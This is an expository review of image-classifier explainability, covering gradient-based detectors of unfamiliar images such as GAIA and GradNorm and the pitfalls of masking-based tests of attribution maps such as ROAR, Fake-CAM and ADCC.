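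Viewers' agreement with wrong labels is most worrying when they don't recognise the object. In a 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, maps did not help people decide whether a label fitted an everyday ImageNet object. On a much harder task, with similar-looking breeds and images altered to mislead the classifier, people did worse with maps than without them. Müller, who also reviews this experiment, suggests that participants who didn't know the breeds took the maps as a reason to accept the classifier's wrong answers.

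## Attribution gradients as a warning sign

A viewer can rarely tell from a single attribution map that an image is unfamiliar. Attribution methods lose most of the gradients' detail when condensing them into a map. Several detectors therefore compute a score directly from the gradients and reject an image when the score crosses a threshold.

### How GAIA turns gradients into a score

*GAIA* starts from the same gradients as Grad-CAM, the derivatives of a class's logit with respect to each cell of each feature map. Neither of its two versions needs training images, unfamiliar images or tuning.

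GAIA-Z counts non-zero gradients. For feature map $k$, with $Z$ grid cells and predicted class $c$, it computes the share of cells whose gradient is not zero:

$$q_k = \frac{1}{Z}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \neq 0\Big\}\Big|$$

It then squares the shares for all feature maps in the chosen layers, adds them up and takes the square root. A high score marks the image as unfamiliar, because in early trials the gradients of unfamiliar images contained far fewer zeros. For example, four feature maps with shares of 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0.25 give a score of 0.61, while shares of 0.75, 1, 0.5 and 0.75 give 1.54.

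GAIA-A averages the gradients over each feature map, which is also how Grad-CAM gets its weights. These averages include more extreme values when the image is unfamiliar. GAIA-A uses all the classes, however, and not only the predicted one. It adds up the logarithms of the 1,000 class probabilities and splits the gradient of this sum into two parts. The inner part runs from a feature map to the network's last feature maps, and the output part runs from there to the sum. The value for feature map $k$ is

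$$a_k = \frac{|\text{average inner gradient}_k|}{\sqrt{|\text{average output gradient}|}}$$

GAIA-A combines these values the same way GAIA-Z combines its shares. Unfamiliar images tend to have larger inner gradients and smaller output gradients than familiar ones, so the division widens the difference between the two groups. If the inner average doubles and the output average falls to a quarter, $a_k$ becomes four times as large.

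GAIA-A is partly a confidence score, because its output part depends on the classifier's confidence. The derivative of the sum with respect to the logit of class $j$ is $1 - 1000\,p_j$, which is zero for every class when all classes are equally probable and −959 for a class with a probability of 0.96.

### What the zero-gradient argument proves

*GAIA* justifies counting zeros with the proposition that a feature gets zero attribution if the derivative of the class score with respect to that feature is zero throughout the analysis. The proof expands the class score as a Taylor series, a sum of terms built from derivatives. Every term that involves the feature contains a derivative with respect to it, so these terms are all zero. The paper then interprets the many non-zero gradients of unfamiliar images as a sign that the network assigns importance to features almost everywhere, which would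 make the attribution map messy and unreliable.

The proposition does not support that last step, because it states only that zero gradients lead to zero attribution. A feature with a non-zero gradient can still contribute nothing to a Grad-CAM map if the feature itself is zero, because the method multiplies the two. It can also be correct for many attributions to be non-zero. In a close-up of a real doormat, for example, threads all over the picture support the label.

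The condition "throughout the analysis" is also stricter than what GAIA-Z measures, which is whether the gradient is zero at one input. For example, the one-variable function used earlier to explain Integrated Gradients has a gradient of zero at an input of 2, yet that input gets an attribution of 1. GAIA-Z therefore has to be judged by how well it detects unfamiliar images.

### Results on ImageNet-1k

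The main test used BiT-S, a ResNet-type convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives the FPR95 in percent. SUN is a second collection of scenes. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to similar training images in feature space. ASH removes weak features and rescales the rest. GradNorm is an earlier gradient-based score from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021).

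| Score | iNaturalist plants | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.1 | 69.5 | 77.1 | 11.6 | 54.3 |
| ASH | 22.2 | 35.4 | 47.7 | 23.3 | 32.2 |
| GradNorm | 50.0 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 54.7 |
| GAIA-A | 29.5 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 37.4 |
| GAIA-Z | 65.1 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 11.3 | 52.9 |

GAIA-Z accepted 11.3% of the texture photographs, compared with 82.7% for MSP, but it was no better than MSP on plants. GAIA-A performed more evenly across image types and halved MSP's average error. ASH, which does not use attribution gradients, had an even lower average error, although *GAIA* notes that ASH's results depend heavily on tuning.

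Few of the plant photographs contain a known object, so faulty test images are unlikely to explain GAIA-A's large advantage over MSP on them. The Places results are much less informative because many of the images in that set do contain known objects.

### Why textures and plants give different results

The nearest-neighbour score shows almost the same pattern as GAIA-Z, with an error of 11.6% on Textures and 59.1% on plants. It uses no gradients, so the low error on textures probably reflects how unusual their features are in this network rather than something only gradients can detect.

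How much of the frame the subject fills may explain part of the pattern. In a ReLU network, a feature's gradient is zero when every path from the feature to the logit passes through a ReLU that is off. A photograph of an object often has a plain background, where many ReLUs may be off. Cloth that fills the frame can turn ReLUs on across the whole grid, leaving few zero gradients. Most plant photographs, like ordinary ImageNet photographs, have a subject and a background, so their share of zero gradients may be normal.

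If this is right, GAIA-Z would also reject a close-up of a real doormat. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but the results on Textures are consistent with it. About 25.6% of the images in Textures contain a known object, and GAIA-Z accepted only 11.3% of the whole set, so it must have rejected more than half of the images with known objects.

Tests of GAIA-A's separate parts also help to explain the difference. The table gives the FPR95 in percent on the same network.

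| Gradients used | Plants | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | 74.4 | 50.1 | 71.0 |
| Output part, all classes | 47.5 | 76.2 | 67.0 |
| Inner part | 59.5 | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| Both parts combined | 29.5 | 40.4 | 37.4 |

The output part, which reflects the class probabilities, worked better on plants, and the inner part on textures. The first row is the most relevant to attribution maps, because viewers normally see a map for the predicted class only. Gradients for that class alone gave an average FPR95 of 71.0%, not far below MSP's 77.0%. Most of GAIA-A's success therefore comes from information that the usual map does not contain.

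### GradNorm and the gradients of the weights

GradNorm measures how far the class probabilities are from a uniform distribution, takes the gradient of this distance with respect to every weight in the final layer, and adds up the absolute values. Each gradient measures how much the distance would change if that weight changed slightly. Huang and colleagues expected larger gradients on familiar images.

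They also showed that the sum splits into two factors. With penultimate features $\phi_i$ and class probabilities $p_c$, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{1000}\Big(\sum_i |\phi_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{1000} |1 - 1000\,p_c|\Big)$$

GradNorm is the product of two factors. The first is the total size of the features, and the second depends on the class probabilities and is zero when they are all equal. A program can compute both without calculating any gradient. On BiT-S, the first factor alone had an average FPR95 of 71.0%, the second 73.2% and their product 54.7%.

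The second factor avoids one weakness of MSP. In the earlier photograph of an ordinary dog, two breeds each got a probability of 0.49, so MSP made the dog look unfamiliar. GradNorm's second factor, divided by 1,000, is about 1.96 for that photograph and 1.92 for one where a single breed gets 0.96. The factor barely changes whether the probability goes to one class or two, as long as the other classes get very little.

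The first factor is less dependable. It relies on familiar images having larger features, but Müller and Hein found the opposite for NINCO photographs in many ImageNet models. GradNorm also did worse on larger BiT-S networks, with an average FPR95 of 55.8% for a 101-layer network of standard width and 66.2% for one three times as wide. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, *GAIA* reports 64.3% for GradNorm, worse than MSP's 50.6%. GAIA-Z reached 3.3% there, so the ranking of gradient scores changes greatly between datasets.

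### Heatmaps designed to reveal unfamiliar images

*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2022) uses a second network, a decoder, instead of attribution gradients. The decoder learns to draw a map that is blank for familiar images and bright for unfamiliar ones. It receives the classifier's penultimate-layer features and predicted class, and the classifier stays unchanged.

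The decoder learns to produce a target map for each image. For a familiar image, the target is zero everywhere. For an unfamiliar one, the target is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the image and the training image of the predicted class with the most similar features. If the classifier labels the linen "doormat", the target shows how the linen differs from the most similar doormat photograph. The detection score is the average brightness of the decoder's map.

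This map is more useful to a suspicious viewer than an attribution map. Grad-CAM highlights some region whenever the evidence for a class is positive, but a good decoder would produce a blank map for a familiar picture. On Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, the method had an average FPR95 of 54.7% with a ResNet-50, compared with 87.9% for MSP and 61.1% for the best other detector. Hornauer and Belagiannis did not test the method on ImageNet-1k or with viewers.

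The location of the bright areas may mean little. A ResNet's penultimate features contain no positions, so the decoder can only estimate them from what it learned in training. The linen and a real doormat would get identical maps if they had identical features and the same label.

The decoder also needs thousands of unfamiliar training images. For Tiny ImageNet, these were 20,000 photographs of scenes, and one of the three test sets also consisted of scenes. Lee and Kang's results suggest that such a detector may partly learn what its training outliers look like, though one of the other test sets contained plants and animals and the other contained textures.

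Kim, Kong and colleagues, in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make unfamiliar images from familiar ones instead of collecting them. They use an activation map to find the object, erase it and fill the gap with its surroundings, then train a detector to reject the resulting images. Using the map helped little. With simple erasure and no filling, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 95.3% when they used the map to choose the region and 95.2% when they erased a random one. On STL-10, which has larger pictures, the figures were 84.3% and 83.4%.

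### Newer networks

*GAIA* performs worse on vision transformers. The paper attributes this to how transformers encode position and to how rarely researchers apply attribution methods to them. The second reason is out of date. *DAVE* (2026) proposes a new attribution method for vision transformers and compares it on ImageNet-1k with six existing methods, three of them designed for transformers.

GAIA-Z has a more basic problem with these networks. Instead of ReLU, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt use GELU, a smooth activation function whose slope is almost never exactly zero. Nearly every gradient would be non-zero for any picture, so a count of zeros could not separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Counting gradients that are almost zero might restore the signal, but the threshold would need tuning.

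Newer training methods can also weaken detection even when the architecture stays the same. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors, of which only GradNorm was gradient-based, on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Averaged over all detectors, AUROC improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Some of the methods that raise accuracy further, such as blending pairs of training photographs, made the features sparser and the top logits more alike, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. GradNorm depends on both the features and the output, so both changes can weaken it.

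A newer method uses the direction of gradients instead of their size. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) observed that the gradients for the predicted class point in similar directions at inputs close to a familiar image, but in conflicting directions around an unfamiliar one. Their method suppresses the features through which these conflicting gradients raise confidence. If the observation holds widely, SmoothGrad hides a useful warning sign, because it averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image and so removes the differences in direction from the map.

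Better networks have so far reduced errors on plants far more than gradient scores have. GAIA-A had an FPR95 of 29.5% with BiT-S, close to the 31.4% that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured for the best detector on a ResNet-50. With EVA02-L, which was trained on much more data, the best detector had an FPR95 of 1.2%.

### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied artefacts, meaning foreign marks or objects in an otherwise ordinary picture. They found that most detectors caught an artefact more easily when its colour resembled the region the classifier relies on. This is an exception to researchers' usual expectation that unfamiliar images are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players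 in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

They tested 40 detectors, including GAIA-A and GradNorm, mainly on classifiers that label skin lesions as malignant or benign. The artefacts were ink marks and colour charts. Of the red, green, purple and black inks, only the red resembles a lesion. The table gives the AUROC in percent for two of the networks.

| Network | Score | Ink, similar | Ink, dissimilar | Chart, similar | Chart, dissimilar |
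|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MSP | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
| | Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| | GradNorm | 75.6 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 71.4 |
| | GAIA-A | 68.9 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | MSP | 69.2 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 58.6 |
| | Mahalanobis | 79.5 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| | GradNorm | 71.2 | 70.7 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| | GAIA-A | 34.8 | 31.2 | 34.2 | 37.2 |

The effect is large for the Mahalanobis distance on ink but small on colour charts. The ink result is less certain than it appears, because only 22 images contained red ink alone, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. The charts provide hundreds of images of most colours. Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts by computer to rule out other differences between the pictures, and the drop remained for most detectors.

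An experiment with chest X-rays gives better evidence of the cause. The classifiers had to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region. The artefacts were small bright or dark squares. The Mahalanobis distance detected the bright squares better, by about 6 percentage points of AUROC. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts and trained new classifiers, the distance detected the dark squares better, by about 4 points.

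They suggest that colour changes mostly move an image along directions in which the features already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to these directions, so it can miss even a large change. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour raised its AUROC on dissimilar ink from 63.6% to 75.8%, which supports this explanation.

On ResNet-18, the effect was modest for both gradient scores, at just over 3 points each. GAIA-A had a bigger problem on the transformer, where its AUROC was 31% to 37%, so it usually ranked pictures with artefacts as more familiar than clean ones. Reversing the score would give up to 69%, but a user would need examples of unfamiliar images to know to reverse it. The comparison somewhat favours GradNorm, because Anthony and colleagues tried many settings for it and reported the best for each kind of artefact, while GAIA-A had only one setting.

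They found the same tendency with ink on metal nuts and pills, using 34 unfamiliar pictures, but did not test ImageNet photographs. Their artefacts leave the main subject in place, unlike a photograph of a fur seal or a close-up of linen. The effect therefore does not contradict the finding that close relatives of known classes are the hardest unfamiliar objects to detect. It suggests that an ImageNet detector could miss a foreign object in a familiar scene because the classifier makes little use of that part of the image.

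### What a program can measure and a viewer cannot see

GAIA's results are compatible with the finding that maps from suitable and unsuitable networks look alike, because a detector can add up thousands of differences that are each too small to see.

Averaging gradient statistics over many feature maps can reveal a difference between familiar and unfamiliar images that is too small for anyone to see in a heat map. Suppose the share of non-zero gradients in a feature map averages 0.50 for familiar images and 0.52 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across images in each group. One feature map would then separate the two groups with an AUROC of only 56%. If 100 such feature maps varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.01, and the AUROC would rise to 92%. Real feature maps are not independent, so the gain would be smaller.

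The usual display also discards much of what the detector uses. Grad-CAM adds up all the feature maps, 2,048 of them in ResNet-50, so differences between them can cancel out. Rescaling the map to its own maximum removes the absolute size of the gradients. The detector has a threshold based on many familiar images, while a viewer may have only one map and not know what is normal for that network.

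A good detection score therefore does not mean that maps of unfamiliar images look strange. Apart from one pair of example maps, the evidence in *GAIA* shows only how well the scores separate groups of images. A user who wants a warning from attribution gradients would do better to display the score next to the map than to look for signs of trouble in the map. Even then, with GAIA-A on BiT-S, more than a third of the unfamiliar images would pass without a warning.

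## Masking experiments: when the explanation method itself creates unfamiliar images

Gradient scores leave the picture as it is, but many other explanation methods, and most tests of explanations, hide part of the picture and record how the output changes. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog "beagle" with a confidence of 0.90, and the confidence falls to 0.40 when we cover the head with a grey square. Part of that fall may be a response to the square itself, because the network never trained on dogs with a grey square for a head. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that the head was the main evidence. If the same square placed over the lawn instead lowers the confidence to 0.70, we can't tell whether the lawn counted as evidence or whether any grey square would lower the confidence by about 0.20.

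### Methods that depend on masked pictures

Occlusion slides a masking square across the picture and records how much the confidence falls at each position. RISE covers the picture with many random patterns and averages them, giving more weight to patterns that leave the class probability high. LIME also uses partly hidden copies of the picture. The insertion and deletion scores use masked pictures too, so they can share the errors of the maps they are meant to check.

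Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, masked ImageNet photographs by replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on unmasked photographs classified 0.5% of the masked ones correctly, compared with 76.7% of the originals. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on photographs masked this way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the masked photographs were unfamiliar.

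Such reactions distort the ranking of maps. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared 14 attribution methods and two controls on 15 combinations of dataset and network. A map of random numbers had an average deletion score of 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. The random map should always come last, but it did so in only 2 of the 15 combinations. The class probability should also fall steadily as important pixels are removed, but it rose in about 35% of the steps.

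Insertion and deletion scores can also contradict each other. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested 11 existing methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score (0.065, against 0.139 for Grad-CAM) and the worst insertion score (0.154, against 0.563). This is probably because its highest-ranked pixels are scattered, so removing or inserting them produces a speckled image. If the network gives the class being scored a low probability whenever the image is speckled, both scores will be low. Masking also made the unfamiliar images tested by Gupta and colleagues unfamiliar in a second way, so the low insertion scores they found are harder to interpret.

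### Confident predictions from a tenth of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) used masking to argue that classifiers themselves "overinterpret" pictures, meaning that they find strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a person.

Carter and colleagues searched for a minimal set of pixels that keeps the confidence above a threshold when the average colour replaces all the others. The direct method masks one pixel at a time, always the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. For a 299 by 299 pixel image, this would take about 4 billion runs of the network, so they used a shortcut for ImageNet. At each step, the program uses the gradient to estimate which 100 pixels it can mask with the least loss of confidence, and masks them. Once it has masked everything, it restores the pixels in reverse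 order until the confidence reaches 0.90. The resulting set is always sufficient, because the program checks the confidence, but a smaller one may exist.

Inception v3 needed on average only 9.1% of an image's pixels to classify it. The class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, to 40.0% for "English foxhound". Most of the pixels it needed were on the plate and table in a photograph of a pizza, and in the sky in a photograph of a traffic light.

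The test with people used CIFAR-10, not ImageNet. Four participants classified 100 pictures with 5%, then 30%, then 50% of the pixels visible, and got 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2% right. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% of the full pictures right. A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of the test pictures correctly from 5% of their pixels. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues judged by eye that the pixels left visible were meaningless.

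They argue that these pixels carry real statistical patterns of the dataset, and that the confidence is not just a quirk of one network. To test this, they kept only 10% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph and trained new networks on the reduced images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Trained on | Full photographs | Selected 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Full photographs | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
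| | Pictures masked the same way | | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Full photographs | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 |
| | Pictures masked the same way | | 65.7 | 55.7 |

An Inception v3 trained and tested only on the selected pixels was nearly as accurate as an ordinary Inception v3 on full photographs. A DenseNet-121 trained on the pixels selected with ResNet-50 also reached 65.7% accuracy, so the patterns were not specific to one architecture.

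### Whether the patterns come from the dataset

The method selects pixels by searching for ones that suit the classifier, much as the search for fooling images did. Carter and colleagues stress that their method, unlike those that make adversarial examples, adds nothing to the picture. But there are an enormous number of ways to keep a tenth of 89,401 pixels, and the search picks one that suits the network. On CIFAR-10, one ResNet-18 reached 94.8% accuracy using 5% of the pixels, but a second ResNet-18 with different random starting weights reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. At least part of what the search finds is therefore specific to one network.

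The retraining experiment is meant to answer this objection, but it has a weakness of its own. The original network helps to select the pixels of the test pictures too, and it bases the selection on its prediction for the full picture. The choice of pixels can therefore pass that prediction on to the new network. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation closely:

| Network that selected the 5% | Its type's accuracy on full pictures (%) | New ResNet-20 (%) | New ResNet-18 (%) | New VGG-16 (%) |
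|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG-16 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Accuracy depends on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network learned from them. A ResNet-20 gets 92.5% with full images but 94.9% with only the 5% of pixels that a ResNet-18 selected. The selection probably reveals what the ResNet-18 predicted, since it is otherwise hard to see how part of an image could be more informative than the whole.

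A random choice of pixels can't reveal a classifier's prediction, yet networks trained on a random 10% of the pixels still reached 64.5% and 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The photographs therefore contain a lot of redundant information. But random pixels are spread over the whole picture, including the object, so this accuracy doesn't show that classifiers rely on plates or sky.

On ImageNet, the selected pixels cluster along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on backgrounds. When they ran the same gradient shortcut on CIFAR-10, it also tended to select pixels near the edges, while the direct method selected different locations for the same networks. Some of the clustering on ImageNet may therefore come from the shortcut.

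Inception v3 classifies many mostly grey images with 90% confidence, even though few people could identify what they show. This doesn't show that the unmasked pixels determine the label when the rest of the photograph is visible.

### Filling the hole with a plausible picture

Instead of a grey square, a generative model can paint something likely into the gap. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the prediction without region $r$ as an average over such fillings:

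$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the visible part of the image and $x_r$ is a filling drawn from the generative model. The method searches for the smallest region that keeps the class score high when the generative model fills in the rest. This takes about one minute per image on one GPU.

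Filling the masked area with a generative model left less of the map outside the box that marks the object than filling it with grey, blur or noise. In a test on 1,533 photographs, the resulting maps also highlighted smaller regions whose replacement lowered the score. That test favoured the method because it used the same generative model to replace the pixels, although two versions with other generated fillings also beat the simple ones. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, found no such benefit when they trained a second network to draw the masks. The box around the highlighted region failed to match the object in 36.1% of photographs without infilling and in 39.4% with the generative model that Chang and colleagues had used.

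Infilling explains the original network, but it measures only what a region adds to what we could guess from its surroundings. If we remove a dog's head, the infilling model may paint another one, because the dog's body is still visible. Suppose it does so in three of four fillings, and the classifier's confidence is 0.90 for each of those and 0.30 for the fourth. The average is 0.75, so the head appears to matter little. The linen is an extreme case. A good infilling model would fill any gap with more of the same weave, so the confidence in "doormat" would stay at 0.96 and no single patch would appear to matter, although the threads are the only evidence.

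Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object that a filled picture can look plausible and still be unfamiliar to the network. Like Li and colleagues, they separate the probability of a label from the probability that the input is familiar. They keep the simple masks but multiply each masked copy's class probability by a familiarity score, so unfamiliar copies count for less. A copy with a class probability of 0.90 and a familiarity of 0.30 counts as 0.27, and one with 0.60 and 0.80 counts as 0.48. The method needs an additional trained detector. It also gives the unmasked picture a familiarity of 1 by definition, so it corrects for the mask but not for an unfamiliar original such as the linen.

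In some tasks, a masked region can be filled with pixels from a real image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes testing attribution maps for detectors of AI-generated images by replacing a region with pixels from a paired source image. Ordinary ImageNet photographs have no paired image to use in this way.

### Retraining on the masked pictures

Hooker and colleagues make masked images familiar by training networks on them. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), replaces the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest with the average colour in both the training and test images, then trains new networks on the altered training images. If the map found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

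The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random maps, and mostly did worse. SmoothGrad also did worse than random maps. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better, and their masks often removed the whole object.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 180 altered versions of each dataset and trained five networks on each version, for a total of 900 per dataset. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that the number of training runs made ROAR impossible on ImageNet, and uses CIFAR-10 instead.

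ROAR also tests a retrained network, not the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information for some network to learn the class. If a classifier recognises beagles by their ears and a map correctly highlights the ears, a network retrained on images without the ears can learn to use the tail. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score.

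The shape of the mask can reveal information here too. A gradient map tends to follow edges, so removing its top pixels may leave a grey outline of the object that a new network can learn to recognise. A random mask leaves no outline, which may be one reason random maps outperform gradient maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR favours blurry maps.

### Networks that tolerate missing regions

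A network can also be trained on incomplete pictures from the start. Carter and colleagues dropped a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. This lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 91.0% on ordinary pictures but raised it from 69.4% to 75.5% on corrupted ones. The network also needed more pixels to make a confident prediction. If the user deploys this network, the masking results apply to the network in use. But training with scattered missing pixels may not prepare it for a large grey square.

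Phang and colleagues continued to train a classifier on masked pictures while a second network learned to draw the masks. The error in locating the object was 33.2%, compared with 36.1% when the classifier was fixed. They point out that the map made with a fixed classifier shows what that classifier uses, whereas the map made with continued training shows what any classifier might use. The map that locates the object more accurately may therefore be less suitable for investigating a wrong label.

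*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its masks are faithful by design to the prediction for the masked picture, so the paper tests separately whether they also explain the prediction for the full picture. In the insertion test, an ordinary Occlusion map overtook the masks once about 60% of the pixels had been restored.

### An absurd map with excellent scores

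In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) invented a useless map, Fake-CAM, to test two popular measures. Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except for one pixel in the top left corner, which is 0. Both measures compare the classifier's confidence before and after the picture is multiplied by a map, which leaves only the highlighted regions. Average Drop is the average percentage of confidence lost, and Average Increase is the percentage of pictures whose confidence rises. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 validation photographs. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that uses masking instead of gradients.

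| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.4 | 47.5 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.0 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 48.5 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 46.0 | 13.3 | 54.2 |

Fake-CAM scores best on the first two measures because it leaves the photograph almost unchanged. A map that hides most of the photograph is penalised both for any evidence it misses and for the unfamiliar image it creates. Fake-CAM does score badly on deletion and insertion with ResNet-50, but with VGG-16 its insertion score was 35.7, well above Grad-CAM's 19.6.

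Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus the drop, one minus the share of the picture that the map highlights, and how little the map changes when recomputed on the masked picture. Fake-CAM gets almost zero because it highlights everything. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, beat this score with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It merely darkens the photograph. If that costs 10% of the confidence, the score is

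$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.9}+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{1}} \approx 0.73$$

Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on ResNet-50 in tests by Poppi and colleagues. The old measures are still used. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the Fake-CAM problem and calls for better methods, but two of its three main measures are Average Increase and ADCC.

### Evaluating maps without unfamiliar pictures

Most new attribution methods still rely on masking for their evidence. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred fillings to make them less dependent on any one filling, but all three create unfamiliar images. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also uses the ROAD test, which fills gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels and needs no retraining. ROAD detected the half-bright map in tests by Domeniconi and colleagues, and they replaced the drop component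 of ADCC with ROAD. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD favours blurry maps, as ROAR does.

Zhang and McMillan show how misleading a masking score can be. They optimised maps directly for the insertion score and reached 0.849 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but their maps were fragmented and looked like noise. When they started from an all-black image and targeted a particular class, the same procedure produced that class for 97.1% of targets. The masking itself had created the evidence, which is also a reason to be cautious about pixels selected by a search.

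They therefore check what happens inside the network by switching off the feature channels whose removal halves the confidence on the original picture, then measuring how much of the insertion score remains. About 82% remained for the optimised maps and 43% for Grad-CAM, so the optimised maps' scores came mostly from features that the original prediction hardly needed. The check can rank methods, but it sets no threshold below which a map counts as faithful. A corresponding check on a vision transformer did not clearly separate the optimised maps from two established methods.

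Attribution maps can be tested without masking when it is known which part of the image identifies the class. Domeniconi and colleagues drew coloured shapes on crowded picture-book backgrounds. They used the same backgrounds for every class, so only the shape could identify the class, and they could compare each map directly with the shape. Of all the measures they tested, Average Drop agreed least with this comparison. The comparison assumes that a network uses the whole shape, though one corner may be enough to recognise a triangle. Results on simple shapes also may not carry over to photographs.

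Nieradzik and colleagues offer the most direct alternative to masking for real photographs. They change every colour value by at most 1/255 of its range, in the direction that worsens the network's prediction, and then undo the changes in the order given by the attribution map. With a good map, the probability recovers quickly. The picture looks the same throughout, and the probability moved in the expected direction in 97% of the steps. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations.

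| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion from blur (higher is better) | Tiny changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.295 | 0.707 | 0.562 |
| Plain gradient | 0.293 | 0.638 | 0.544 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.786 | 0.477 |
| Edge detector | 0.332 | 0.564 | 0.315 |
| Random numbers | 0.302 | 0.528 | 0.281 |

The random map came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations, which no other measure achieved. But the test favours gradients by construction. With a step of $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and a loss $L$ that measures how wrong the prediction is, undoing the change to colour value $i$ lowers the loss by about

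$$\varepsilon\,\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The best order is therefore roughly the order of the gradients. The test shows which pixels the network is sensitive to under small changes to the picture, not what would happen if the dog's head were missing. This helps explain why SmoothGrad ranks first here but does worse than random in ROAR.

Nieradzik and colleagues tested their method on photographs from ImageNet, photographs of pets and chest X-rays, but not on pictures of things outside the classifier's label list. The method would be easy to apply to the linen picture because it needs neither a generative model nor new training and barely changes the picture. It could show whether the attribution map finds the threads that the "doormat" score is most sensitive to, but not whether the label is wrong.
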